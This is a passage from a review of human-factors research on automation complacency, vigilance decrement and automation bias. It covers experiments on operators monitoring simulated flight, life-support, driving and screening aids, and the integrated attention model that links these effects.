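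Mind wandering means thinking about something other than the task. It can begin in the first minute of a watch and last only seconds, and a person may do it on purpose or without noticing. Gouraud and colleagues report estimates from different studies that people spend 24% to 60% of their time mind wandering.

| | Automation complacency | Vigilance decrement | Fatigue | Mind wandering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
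| Does it need automation? | Yes, by definition | No | No, but long supervision can cause it | No |
| Does it grow with time on task? | Often, as the person gets used to the system | Yes, by definition | Usually, though sleep loss can cause it beforehand | Usually |
| Does it need competing work? | Yes, in the best-known experiments | No | No | No, and dull tasks encourage it |
| Does it depend on the system's reliability? | Yes, especially on whether reliability stays constant | Only indirectly, because a reliable system gives fewer failures to detect | Not directly | One small experiment found no effect |
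| Does rest cure it? | Probably not, if it comes from what the person expects of the system | Largely, for a time | Yes, if the rest or sleep is long enough | Perhaps briefly |

Either complacency or the vigilance decrement could cause detection to fall over time. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, after about 20 minutes, people with constant automation began to miss more failures than people with varying automation. Fading vigilance alone cannot explain that gap, because both groups had been doing the same three tasks for the same time.

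If people get worse at detecting failures as automation becomes more reliable, that is also weaker evidence of complacency than it appears. A more reliable system fails less often, and people are worse at detecting rare signals even without automation, so the rarity of failures might explain the whole effect. The 1993 experiment avoided this problem too, because the groups with constant and varying automation faced the same number of failures on average.

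### One failure in half an hour

Real automation may fail only once in an operator's career, but participants in the 1993 experiment met failures throughout. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) therefore used one failure per 30-minute session. One group did all three flight tasks from the 1993 experiment at the same time, a second only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. The failure came in either the first or the last ten minutes.

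Most people caught the failure when monitoring the engines was their only task, as often late in the session as early. With all three flight tasks, only about half caught it, and fewer did late than early. Detection on the simple vigilance task also declined with time.

These results suggest that the effects of competing work and time can combine. People with three tasks did worse than people who only monitored the engines, and worse still when the failure came late. Someone might miss a late failure both because she is busy steering and because her attention has faded, so a single label would leave out one of the causes.

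It is less certain that the late misses came from a vigilance decrement. By the last ten minutes, participants had also seen the automation work perfectly for longer, so they had more reason to leave the engines to it. The decline on the simple task shows that time can have an effect without this experience, but not how much of the decline with three tasks had the same cause.

Neither of the main accounts of vigilance easily explains the results for all three groups. If watching uses up resources, monitoring a complex display should be more tiring than the simple task, yet only the simple task showed a decline. Under-stimulation could explain that difference, but then the people with three tasks should have had the least trouble. Perhaps the simple task became dull, while the people with three tasks became tired or increasingly complacent. A small decline may also have been hidden among the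 people who only monitored the engines, because so many of them caught the failure. Each participant met only one failure, so the experiment could not measure how her own detection changed.

When people had three tasks, they were also worse at catching the automation failure than at catching engine malfunctions under manual control. This suggests that automation was part of the cause, but the comparison is imperfect. Under manual control, people have to catch every malfunction themselves, so they usually see more of them, and frequent malfunctions are easier to catch.

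### Tired people who checked more

Since 2009, Manzey and his colleagues have reported that people check an automated aid more when they are tired. If complacency were a form of tiredness, tired people should check it less. The researchers had reason to expect less checking, because earlier research on process control had found that operators who were short of sleep looked up less information.

In one experiment, 32 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system, once during the day and once between 4 and 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. An aid diagnosed faults, and the students could open the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis. The experimenters warned them that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect and told them to check it.

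| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary readings checked | 92% | 97% |
| Time before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| People who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis near the end of each person's second session, which was during the day for half of them and at night for the others. Those working at night took longer and opened more of the necessary readings. Tiredness could have slowed them down, but it doesn't explain why they opened more readings. They seem to have known they were tired and taken more care to avoid mistakes.

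With this extra care, participants found the night session more effortful and were slower at a secondary task, clicking an icon to confirm a communication link. This may be why the result does not extend to a busy control room, where an exhausted operator might have no effort to spare. Participants also knew they were in an experiment, and only eight people in total followed the wrong diagnosis, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Even so, the experiment shows that complacency can fall as fatigue rises.

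### Does reliable automation make the mind wander?

In their 2017 review, Gouraud and colleagues suggested that complacency might lead to mind wandering. An operator who thinks the system needs little supervision may use the attention she saves to think about something else. They cited a simulator study in which pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they were not interacting with the system. They also acknowledged that mind wandering might instead make complacency more likely.

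The same researchers tested part of this idea in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018). Sixteen volunteers supervised an autopilot that steered a simulated drone around obstacles. In one session, the autopilot chose the wrong side on 40% of 67 occasions; in another, on a different day, it did so on 7%. About every two minutes, participants reported on screen what they had been thinking about and how much they trusted the system.

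Participants' average trust was 3.8 out of 5 with the more reliable autopilot and 2.9 with the less reliable one, but reliability had no measurable effect on how often they reported thoughts unrelated to the task. These thoughts became more common over time, rising from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. When participants' minds wandered, their pupils were slightly smaller and they blinked a little more, which Gouraud and colleagues took as signs of less engagement with the screen.

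Participants still caught 87% of the less reliable autopilot's errors and 92% of the more reliable one's. (The paper assigns these figures to the opposite conditions, apparently by mistake, since the more reliable autopilot made only five errors.) An orange circle appeared when the drone came too close to an obstacle, which may have alerted participants in time when their minds had wandered.

This is evidence against treating mind wandering as a sign of excessive trust, but weaker evidence against a link between mind wandering and complacency. Participants had no competing task apart from answering questions, and the 1993 experiment also found no effect of varying reliability when there was no competing task. An effect on mind wandering could also be too small to detect with 16 people, or could take months of work with a reliable system to develop.

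### Partly automated driving

Drivers of partly automated cars have to watch the road while the car steers and controls its speed. Solís-Marcos and colleagues cite research by Körber and colleagues in which drivers became progressively less vigilant during a partly automated highway drive, and they associate this decline with passive fatigue. But the decline alone doesn't show how much automation contributed to it.

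In their own experiment, Solís-Marcos and colleagues looked for an effect too quick for fatigue to explain. Twenty young drivers each completed six simulated drives of about five minutes, three manual and three partly automated. While driving, they listened to a series of tones and pressed a button after each high one. The researchers recorded the P3, a brain response that peaks about a third of a second after such a tone and tends to be larger when a person gives the tone more attention.

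The P3 was smaller during automated drives than during manual ones, and drivers found the automated drives less demanding. The P3 also shrank as the session went on, and drivers reported feeling less alert. The researchers varied the order of the drives, so they could separate the effect of automation from that of time.

The smaller response during automated driving fits under-stimulation better than the kind of complacency seen in 1993. If drivers had shifted attention from the automated driving to the tones, their response to the tones should have grown. Instead, they seem to have devoted less attention overall. However, a simple listening task may not have needed the attention that automation freed. The experiment also did not test whether drivers would miss a dangerous failure.

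The difference affects what an employer should do. Sharpe and colleagues suggest studying measures such as structured rotation, in which people take turns at monitoring, and machines that adapt to the operator's state. They also warn that people who supervise AI systems may disengage as the systems become more reliable, though they argue this from existing research and did not test it. Rotation should help someone whose vigilance is fading, but it may do little for someone who neglects the engine gauges because she is busy managing fuel. Giving a bored operator extra work could even encourage complacency, which tends to appear when tasks compete for attention.

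### How a study can tell them apart

To separate these effects, a study needs a manual control condition, failures at different times, and a measure of attention. The following detection rates are from a hypothetical experiment.

| | First ten minutes | Last ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 90% | 80% |
| Automated system | 75% | 50% |

Under manual control, detection falls by 10 percentage points between the first and last ten minutes. Automation lowers detection by 15 points in the first ten minutes, before anyone has had long to tire. If the effects of time and automation simply added together, detection with automation would be 65% in the last ten minutes, but it is 50%.

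That remaining difference could have at least two explanations. People may have come to rely more on the system as it kept working, or watching a machine may be duller than doing the task by hand. A rest break would help to distinguish them. If detection returned to 75% after the break, boredom or fatigue would be the better explanation. If people had learned to expect no failures, they should go on missing them after the break. The experimenter would also have to make malfunctions equally rare in both conditions, so that automation did not change how often people had something to detect.

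Researchers can then measure attention to see what people were doing when they missed a failure. An eye tracker could show that they were looking at the fuel display instead of the engine gauges. That would be evidence of complacency if they also checked the gauges less often than the stated standard requires. But a person whose mind is wandering may look at the right gauge and still miss the failure. To detect that, researchers would need to ask what she was thinking about or record her brain's response to what she saw.

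## How does the integrated attention model link complacency and automation bias?

Before 2010, researchers mostly treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed that both can come from the same chain of causes, in which a person pays too little attention to the information that would reveal a machine's mistake. How the machine fails determines whether the person makes an omission error or a commission error.

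### From complacency potential to error

The integrated attention model starts with complacency potential, a person's tendency to attend less to an automated system. Someone with a high complacency potential does not necessarily check the system less. The tendency depends on features of the system, including how reliable and consistent it is and how much of the work it does, and on the person's attitudes, personality and experience with the system.

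Whether an operator's potential for complacency becomes an attentional bias depends on her workload, how accountable she feels for the result, and her own state, such as tiredness. The bias draws her attention away from the automated task and from readings that might contradict the machine. An operator who considers a system flawless may keep watching it if she has nothing else to do, but she will probably look at it less if she also has pumps to adjust and a telephone to answer.

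An operator with an attentional bias may not look at a reading at all, or may look at it without taking it in. Either way, the operator loses situation awareness, human factors researchers' term for perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will come next. Wickens places both complacency and automation bias at the level of perception. In his account, complacent people stop looking at the process and so do not notice a failure, while people with automation bias do what the machine recommends without looking at the data behind it.

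While the system works, this loss of awareness has no visible effect. A supervisor who sees only results cannot tell a careful operator from one who has stopped checking, and may even prefer the one who has stopped, because that operator gets more other work done.

### The two feedback loops

The outcome then changes the operator's complacency potential. If she checks less and nothing goes wrong, she learns that checking less is safe, and her complacency potential rises. Psychologists call this learned carelessness. Experiencing a failure lowers her complacency potential.

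Parasuraman and Manzey described these loops in words, but made-up numbers can show how they work. Suppose an operator in a chemical plant uses an aid that diagnoses faults. Her complacency potential, which ranges from 0 to 1, starts at 0.2. Each diagnosis that seems correct closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, and each failure she notices halves her potential. The chance that she skips a check is her potential multiplied by 0.2 on a quiet shift or by 0.9 on a busy one.

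| Point in the sequence | Complacency potential | Chance of checking, quiet shift | Chance of checking, busy shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first diagnosis | 0.20 | 96% | 82% |
| After 5 correct diagnoses | 0.53 | 89% | 53% |
| After 10 correct diagnoses | 0.72 | 86% | 35% |
| After a failure she notices | 0.36 | 93% | 68% |
| After 8 more correct diagnoses | 0.72 | 86% | 35% |

After ten correct diagnoses, the operator's complacency potential is the same on either shift, but she is much less likely to check when she is busy. If the eleventh diagnosis is wrong and she is busy, she has a 65% chance of ordering the wrong repair without looking at the readings that contradict the diagnosis. When the repair fails and she realises why, she becomes more careful, but in this example eight correct diagnoses are enough to undo that effect. The model itself does not specify how long the effect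 should last.

The operator must also notice the failure. If the fault clears up by itself, or the next shift deals with it, the wrong diagnosis looks to her like another success, and her complacency potential rises to 0.75. People who check less also notice fewer failures, which weakens the feedback loop that should make them more careful. On the Royal Majesty, each hourly GPS position would have looked to the officers like another correct one.

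According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, simple practice does not overcome complacency. These loops may explain why, since practice with a system that works is more uneventful use, which should raise complacency potential. Wickens recommends letting people experience a system failure in training, so that their first one does not happen at work.

### Why the claim is one of overlap

Parasuraman and Manzey exclude two groups from this explanation. The first is users who do not know enough to check. A trainee who cannot interpret the gauges may follow a wrong diagnosis while paying full attention, and she needs instruction. The second is people who attend to the contradictory evidence but discount it. An experienced operator may read every gauge correctly, notice that the readings contradict the aid, and follow the aid anyway because she thinks the computer is better at diagnosis.

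Automation bias originally included discounting, in which an operator sees contradictory information but follows the computer anyway, so the model covers only the cases of automation bias in which attention failed. Complacency also occurs without automation bias, as when someone monitoring an autopilot misses a failure but has no advice to follow. Parasuraman and Manzey therefore call the two "different manifestations of overlapping automation-induced phenomena". If the two only overlap, remedies for inattention, such as a louder alarm or a lighter workload, might help an operator who did not look at the gauges but would do little for one who read them and still chose the computer.

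### Does trust move attention?

Parasuraman and Manzey suggest that the shift in attention may begin with trust. An operator who trusts a system leaves it to run by itself, and its steady performance then confirms her trust. If this is right, people who trust a system more should monitor it less.

The evidence for this is mixed. Bagheri and Jamieson compared trust ratings with monitoring in 2004 and found no such link. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. In both of their studies, people trusted more reliable systems more and monitored them less well. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, seems to describe the same studies and also reports that people with higher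 trust monitored less well overall.

A link like this can appear even if trust has no effect on monitoring, when researchers pool data from people who used systems of different reliability. Suppose people with a less reliable system rate their trust at 3 out of 5 and catch 80% of failures, while people with a more reliable one rate it at 4 and catch 60%. In the pooled data, people with more trust will catch fewer failures, even if trust makes no difference among people using the same system. Higher reliability could have raised trust and reduced monitoring separately.

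Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between people's trust ratings and their behaviour. The average correlation between trust and reliance, which she calls dependence, was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in reliance. Individual correlations ranged from -0.23 to 0.71. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also found a low average correlation. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, they found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance.

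Most of these studies measured whether people used a system or agreed with it. There is less evidence about monitoring, but it fits the model somewhat better. Patton found three correlations between trust and eye movements, averaging -0.31, so people with more trust tended to look less. Two came from the same 35 drivers in *Keep Your Scanners Peeled* (Hergeth et al., 2016), who did another visually demanding task while in a simulated automated car. Hergeth and colleagues described the relationship as consistent, but with so few drivers, correlations of -0.25 and -0.27 could easily be due to chance. The third correlation, from Muir and Moray (1996), was based on six people.

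A fourth result is in the opposite direction. In an experiment by Pak and colleagues (2012), 45 people could reveal more information before accepting or rejecting a system's suggestion. As Patton records it, those with more trust revealed more (0.35). Including this result weakens the average to -0.14. Patton had a reason to also calculate the average without it, since revealing and interpreting information takes more effort than glancing at a display. But of the four results, this one comes closest to measuring how people verify advice, so it matters most for automation bias.

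Trust could still have an influence, because the correlations compare different people, whereas the model describes how one person changes while using a system. Two people may also trust a system equally but differ in how well they think they would perform without it. In Patton's own experiments, which included a simulated warehouse and a search for hostile ships, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves.

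Experiments that change the workload are more of a problem for the idea that trust drives the shift. Patton reports that Zhang and Yang (2017) found that people looked less at an automated task as their workload rose, although their trust stayed the same. Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) found that people looked less under a higher workload even though they trusted the system less. Rising trust cannot explain either result, but the model allows workload to affect attention directly. An operator might also look at a gauge less often because she has rarely seen it change. This is "expectancy" in Wickens's SEEV model, and it requires no opinion about the machine. The integrated model would need little change if trust were only one of several influences.

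### A network that learns not to respond

Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000), in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, had already offered an explanation of complacency that does not depend on trust. A connectionist model is a computer simulation of many simple connected units, in which experience strengthens or weakens the connections. Their network learns which response goes with which event. While automation handles a task, the operator does not need to respond, so the network learns to withhold its response and is then less ready to respond when the automation fails.

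The simulation reproduces the basic complacency effect, the effects of task complexity and of varying the automation's reliability, and the finding that people monitor better if they sometimes get control of the task back. Learning explains this last finding, because a period of manual control gives the operator practice in responding. Neither of Parasuraman and Manzey's loops covers it, because the operator can take over without the automation ever having failed.

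People can learn to withhold a response without shifting attention from one task to another. But this learning cannot fully explain why people miss failures, because in the 1993 experiment people who had only the gauges to monitor caught nearly all the failures. Other tasks must interfere with detection somehow, and whether to call that interference a limit on attention is partly a matter of wording.

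The network also explains less than the integrated model. All four findings are about monitoring, and an operator who has learned not to respond will make omission errors. But ordering the wrong repair is a response, so learning not to respond doesn't explain this kind of commission error. The operator would also have to learn to connect the aid's recommendation directly with an action.

The two explanations make different predictions about where people look. An operator whose attention has shifted should look at the gauges less before she misses a failure, whereas one who has only learned to withhold a response might look as often as before and still fail to act. Reproducing known findings shows only that a mechanism could produce them. This limit also applies to Parasuraman and Manzey's model, which they built from a review of existing experiments.

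### Which predictions could fail?

The model's feedback loops give its clearest predictions, which are that people will check less during uneventful use, before they have made any error, and will check more after a failure they notice but not after one they miss. Researchers could test these predictions by recording which readings people open. The model also implies that heavier competing work will reduce checking most among people with high complacency potential, which researchers could test if they measured that potential beforehand.

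Other parts of the model are too loosely specified to be proved wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey call it a "heuristic framework" for further research, and it names many influences without always giving their direction or size. For example, it doesn't specify the direction in which the operator's state acts, so it is compatible with the finding that students checked an aid more after a night without sleep, but it would have been equally compatible with their checking less.

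Complacency potential raises the problem that Dekker and Hollnagel identified. If a researcher infers that people have a high potential because they check little, that potential cannot also explain why they check little. Measuring it with a questionnaire before people start work would avoid this problem, if the scores predict who will check less.

"Looking without seeing" causes a similar difficulty. Suppose an operator opens every reading and still follows a wrong diagnosis. A defender of the model can claim that she did not take the readings in, while a critic can claim that she took them in and discounted them. Her eye movements would be the same in both cases. Researchers could ask her immediately afterwards what the readings were. The pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that were not there recalled what they expected to see. So if the operator correctly reports a reading that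 contradicted the aid, she probably did take it in. If so, inattention to that reading cannot explain her mistake.

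## Do complacency and automation bias share one attentional mechanism?

To test whether inattention lies behind both complacency and automation bias, researchers need to know what people attended to before they went wrong. Experiments that recorded this partly support the integrated attention model. In two experiments with the same simulation, nearly half of the people who followed a wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings needed to check it. The rest had opened all of them, so their errors are harder to explain.

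### Where people look while monitoring

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) recorded the eye movements of air traffic controllers who were looking for aircraft on conflicting paths, with and without an aid that announced conflicts. Controllers who missed a conflict had looked at the radar less with the aid than without it. These recordings showed a shift of attention that researchers had only inferred in the 1993 complacency experiment, from the failures people missed.

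Putting an automated display where people are already looking does not ensure that they monitor it well, so looking elsewhere is not the whole problem. Duley and colleagues (1997) superimposed the displays, and people still monitored the automation poorly. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, cite a similar result from a flight simulator, in which pilots looked at the flight computer's mode indicator but still made errors about its mode.

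Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means failing to notice something in plain view because attention is elsewhere. It is like glancing at a watch and, a moment later, being unable to say what time it was. If automation bias has the same cause as complacency, we should also find that some people who follow wrong advice never looked at the evidence, and that others looked without taking it in.

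### A simulation that records what people check

Most of the evidence on this question comes from AutoCAMS, the simulation of a space capsule's life-support system that Manzey and his colleagues also used to study tired operators. The system controls oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically until a fault occurs, such as a leaking or stuck-open valve. An alarm then comes on, and the operator has to identify the fault and order the right repair. During the repair, she controls the affected part manually. She also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute.

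An aid can name the fault for her. To check its diagnosis, she can look at tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each of these stays hidden until she clicks on it, and then appears for ten seconds. The computer logs every click. Because each fault has its own pattern of symptoms, Manzey and his colleagues could list the readings that someone needs in order to confirm each diagnosis. The simplest faults require two readings. The most complex require two readings and two changes to the controls, to see how the system responds. (Complete checking is a strict benchmark, and not always the best use of an operator's time.)

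Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used this list as a benchmark for what people opened. Every group checked less than the benchmark, and the 21% of participants who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked least. In another experiment, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), 75% followed a wrong diagnosis. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary of the two studies, only a minority of those who had opened everything necessary followed the wrong diagnosis, and people who had never experienced a failure of the aid checked less than those who had.

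These results fit the model well. People accepted a wrong diagnosis because they had not looked at the evidence against it, much as the controllers in Metzger and Parasuraman's study missed conflicts because they had looked less at the radar.

### People who opened every reading

The next experiments complicated this explanation. In the first of two that Manzey and colleagues reported in 2012, 56 engineering students learned to identify and repair faults, then worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. One group of 14 worked without help throughout. The other three groups had aids in blocks two to four. One aid gave only a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and the third carried out the repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The experimenters warned students with an aid that it could be wrong and told them to check it.

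The aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly in a row and then misdiagnosed another. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault, so the aid caused most of the aided students' errors.

Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to discover the mistake, and only seven had not. On average, students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened about as many of the necessary readings as those who rejected it.

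Students who caught the mistake spent much longer on each reading when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept the same pace. Manzey and colleagues took this as a sign that the second group had looked at the readings without taking them in. They thought it unlikely that these students had noticed the contradiction and dismissed it, because the students were well trained and the readings clearly ruled out the diagnosis.

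The timing suggests that the students who erred had not noticed anything odd, but it does not establish that they were paying less attention beforehand. Someone who notices a contradiction will slow down to think about it, so the extra time may result from noticing rather than cause it. In the earlier blocks, when the aid was right, students who would later miss its mistake spent as long on each reading as the others did. If inattention had been building up in those students, it did not affect their pace. A student could also have noticed a strange reading but dismissed it instantly, assuming the computer was right.

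The comparison between aids also counts somewhat against the view that too little checking explains the errors. Students whose aid carried out the repair accepted its diagnoses in about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the other two groups. On the most complex faults, they also skipped more of the necessary steps. Yet five of these 14 students followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with six and seven in the other groups. With 14 people in each group, a real difference could easily have gone undetected, but nothing suggests that the group that checked least also erred most.

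One other result fits the idea that attention moves to competing work. Students with the most automated aid got better at recording carbon dioxide as soon as they had the aid, while the other aided groups improved more slowly. However, this aid also spared them the work of managing the repair, so they may have had time for the recording task without spending less time on their checks.

### Three routes to a wrong repair

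Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why people open the right readings and still err. All 88 participants were engineering students using the most automated aid, which gave a wrong diagnosis at the end. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the diagnosis, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened and how the critical readings related to one another.

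Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. By combining the log with their answers, the researchers could distinguish three routes to the error.

| Route | What the log showed | What the student could report | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not looking | At least one necessary reading left unopened | Not needed to classify the error | 6 |
| Looking without processing | All necessary readings opened | Could not correctly report what they indicated | 4 |
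| Discounting | All necessary readings opened | Reported the contradiction correctly | 1 |

The student who discounted the readings could not give a clear reason for his decision. A paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey has the same figures and probably describes the same experiment, so the two should not count as separate evidence.

Not looking is the strongest case for a shared mechanism. A student who orders a repair without opening the gauges does what a complacent operator does, except that the student has a recommendation to act on. Looking without processing resembles what Duley and colleagues found in monitoring, and Manzey and colleagues count it as another form of inattention. If it is, attention explains 10 of the 11 errors. The mechanism doesn't explain discounting, as Parasuraman and Manzey acknowledged.

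There is less reason to call this inattention than there is when people don't look at all. Three of the four students in this group said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis had been right. It was actually much lower. They may never have taken in the number, and worked out an answer from the diagnosis when asked. That would be inattention. But they may also have read the number and interpreted it as normal because the aid had led them to expect that. In that case, the advice changed how they judged the evidence, which is closer to what Mosier and Skitka originally had in mind. Or they may have seen the low value, dismissed it and misremembered it a minute later, like the pilots who recalled signs of an engine fire that had not been there.

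Recall was much better among the 77 students who caught the mistake, only four of whom could not remember all the necessary readings they had checked. This supports the distinction between people who processed the readings and people who did not. But surprising information is easy to remember, so students who noticed that a flow was far too low would remember it however closely they had been paying attention a moment earlier.

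The first experiment had no questionnaire, so the 11 students in it who checked completely could have either looked at the readings without processing them or discounted what they read. Across both experiments, 13 of the 29 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked incompletely and the other 16 completely. The log counts a check as incomplete if one necessary reading is missing, so not all 13 are clear cases. Some of them had opened other readings that contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

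Incomplete checking is not enough to cause the error, either. Almost all the students who had not experienced a failure skipped some checks, but only a minority of them followed the wrong diagnosis. A student who skips one reading can still catch the mistake from the other readings.

### Did people become more careless?

The second experiment also tested the model's two feedback loops, in which success makes people less careful and failure makes them more careful. The aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave every student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one at the end. The next table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis.

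| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

An earlier failure made students less likely to make the error. Two of the 44 who had experienced one made it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. Among the students who received 20 correct diagnoses, those with an early failure also opened more of the necessary readings (97.4% compared with 92.0%).

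There is no similar evidence that the aid's success made students careless. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses did not follow the wrong one more often than students who had seen five, and they did not open fewer of the necessary readings as the session went on. In the first experiment, students also kept checking the necessary readings, at a rate of about 93.5%, over three blocks with an aid. They stopped opening readings that were useful but not necessary, which looks more like learning an efficient routine than growing complacent.

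The model's clearest prediction is that people check less during uneventful use, but the students did not cut back on the checks that mattered. Manzey and colleagues still concluded that their results as a whole support the model. In the model's defence, the sessions lasted a few hours, and the carelessness it describes may take months or years to develop. The students may also have kept clicking but paid less attention to what they opened, which the log would not record.

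Trust followed the model more closely. It rose over the first three blocks among students with no early failure, then fell sharply when the aid failed. An early failure also cut trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But the students who had lost trust kept checking almost everything even after regaining it. This is more evidence that trust ratings are a poor guide to how much people check. It also suggests that one failure in training could affect behaviour for at least a couple of hours.

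### Missing advice and wrong advice at the first failure

People handle a machine's first failure worse than its later ones. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, attributes this to surprise. Operators who have stopped monitoring may not notice the failure. If they do notice, they may not understand the situation, because the machine has been making the decisions, and their own skills may have faded.

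An aid's first failure is hard to study because each participant can experience it only once. In experiments with many failures, such as Skitka's flight simulation, most of the data come from people who have already had a chance to discover that the aid errs. Those experiments may underestimate how badly people would respond to an aid that had never failed them before.

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared complacency with automation bias by studying how people responded to an aid's first failure. Participants managed a simulated process with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice. This design kept the two groups' expectation of an error equal, which earlier comparisons of missing and wrong advice had not done.

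Wrong advice reduced the accuracy of people's diagnoses much more than missing advice did. Missing advice mainly slowed people down and reduced their accuracy only modestly. Wickens and colleagues interpreted the effect of wrong advice as automation bias and the effect of missing advice as complacency, and concluded that automation bias is the more serious problem.

The two effects had different consequences, but they could still have the same cause. Suppose that 40 of every 100 operators have stopped attending to the readings, and that anyone who diagnoses a fault by hand gets it right 90% of the time. If the aid gives no advice, all 100 have to diagnose the fault themselves, and about 90 get it right, though the inattentive ones start late. If the aid gives wrong advice, the 40 inattentive operators accept it, and only 54 of the other 60 get the diagnosis right. The same inattention leads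 to 10 errors when there is no advice and 46 when the advice is wrong, because wrong advice gives inattentive operators an answer to act on.

The results fit two separate mechanisms as well as they fit a single shared one. Some people who received wrong advice may have read the gauges but accepted the computer's diagnosis anyway, which was impossible when the computer offered none. Accuracy and response time cannot distinguish between these possibilities without a record of what people checked.

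In an experiment with a simulated robotic arm, following bad guidance was less harmful than failing to monitor, the reverse of what Wickens and colleagues found in 2015. As Wickens describes it, some participants steered the arm by hand along a guidance line on the screen, while others watched an autopilot follow the line. After six correct trials, the system received the wrong coordinates, and the line led the arm into a table. A hazard warning failed at the same time. The misleading line had little effect on people steering by hand, but those watching the autopilot did much worse.

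Attention could explain the difference. A person who steers an arm has to keep watching it, so she is likely to notice a table in its path, whereas someone who receives a diagnosis can order a repair without looking at any gauges. Wickens reports that a computer model of where people look predicted the size of the loss under the autopilot. If so, how far the task keeps a person's attention on the evidence matters more than whether the machine advises or acts.

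Attempts to change attention have had mixed results. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014) gave some participants instructions meant to make them more engaged and accountable. Performance suffered when the aid first failed, and the instructions made comparatively little difference. Either the instructions did not make people more attentive, or greater attention did not help much.

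A better display helped more in a study Wickens describes, in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a run of good advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would put an aircraft in conflict with a third one. Half the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft from the side, with their altitudes. This display improved routine performance a little and greatly reduced the harm from the aid's first failure.

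If people had been discounting the evidence against the aid, showing it more clearly should have helped little. But participants without the extra display had only a view from above, which showed vertical movements poorly. The experiment therefore shows that people will use good evidence when they have it, but not that they had stopped attending to evidence already on the screen.

### Errors by people who are paying attention

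In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) offer a rival explanation for many of these errors. They argue that people using a computer often miss things because they are reasoning under uncertainty, not because they are complacent. Their explanation covers only omission errors, where the computer gives no alert.

Much of their evidence comes from breast cancer screening. Specialists examine X-ray images and decide whether to recall a woman for further tests, and a computer marks areas they might have overlooked. In an experiment the group published in 2004, specialists detected 46% of a set of cancers without the computer, but only 21% when they used it and it failed to mark those cancers.

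Alberdi and colleagues suggest three ways this could happen. The specialist may search the image less thoroughly. She may change her mind about a suspicious area because the computer has not marked it, even though its makers intended the marks only to draw attention and the rules forbid her to do this. Or she may require stronger signs of cancer before recalling a woman whose image has no mark.

The last of these can be reasonable. Suppose that specialists see 1,000 slightly suspicious areas, of which 100 are cancer, and that they should recall a woman whenever the risk is above 5%. Working alone, they would recall all 1,000, since the risk is 10%. Now suppose that a computer marks 90 of the cancers and 180 of the harmless areas. Only 10 of the 730 unmarked areas are cancer, a risk of 1.4%, so the specialists should now recall only the women with marked areas. This spares 720 healthy women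 further tests but misses 10 cancers that the specialists would have caught alone.

Detection of those 10 cancers falls from 100% to zero, though the specialists may have looked carefully at each one. An experimenter who counted only the cancers that the computer missed would find a large omission effect even if no specialist had been inattentive.

The reasoning can still go wrong if a specialist knows how often the computer marks cancers in general but not how often it marks the kind in front of her. If it marks only half of a difficult kind, then 50 of 770 unmarked areas are cancer, a risk of 6.5%, and she should recall the woman after all. Alberdi and colleagues found evidence that people relied on the computer for cancers that were hard to detect. Specialists most want help with these cases, but a missing mark may also be least informative in them.

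In their study, specialists made such errors even when they reported mistrusting the computer, which counts against the suggestion that trust starts the shift of attention. Alberdi and colleagues also describe errors that neither complacency nor automation bias covers. If a correct mark is among many obviously false ones, a specialist may dismiss them all and miss a cancer the computer found. Examining false marks also leaves less time to search the rest of the image.

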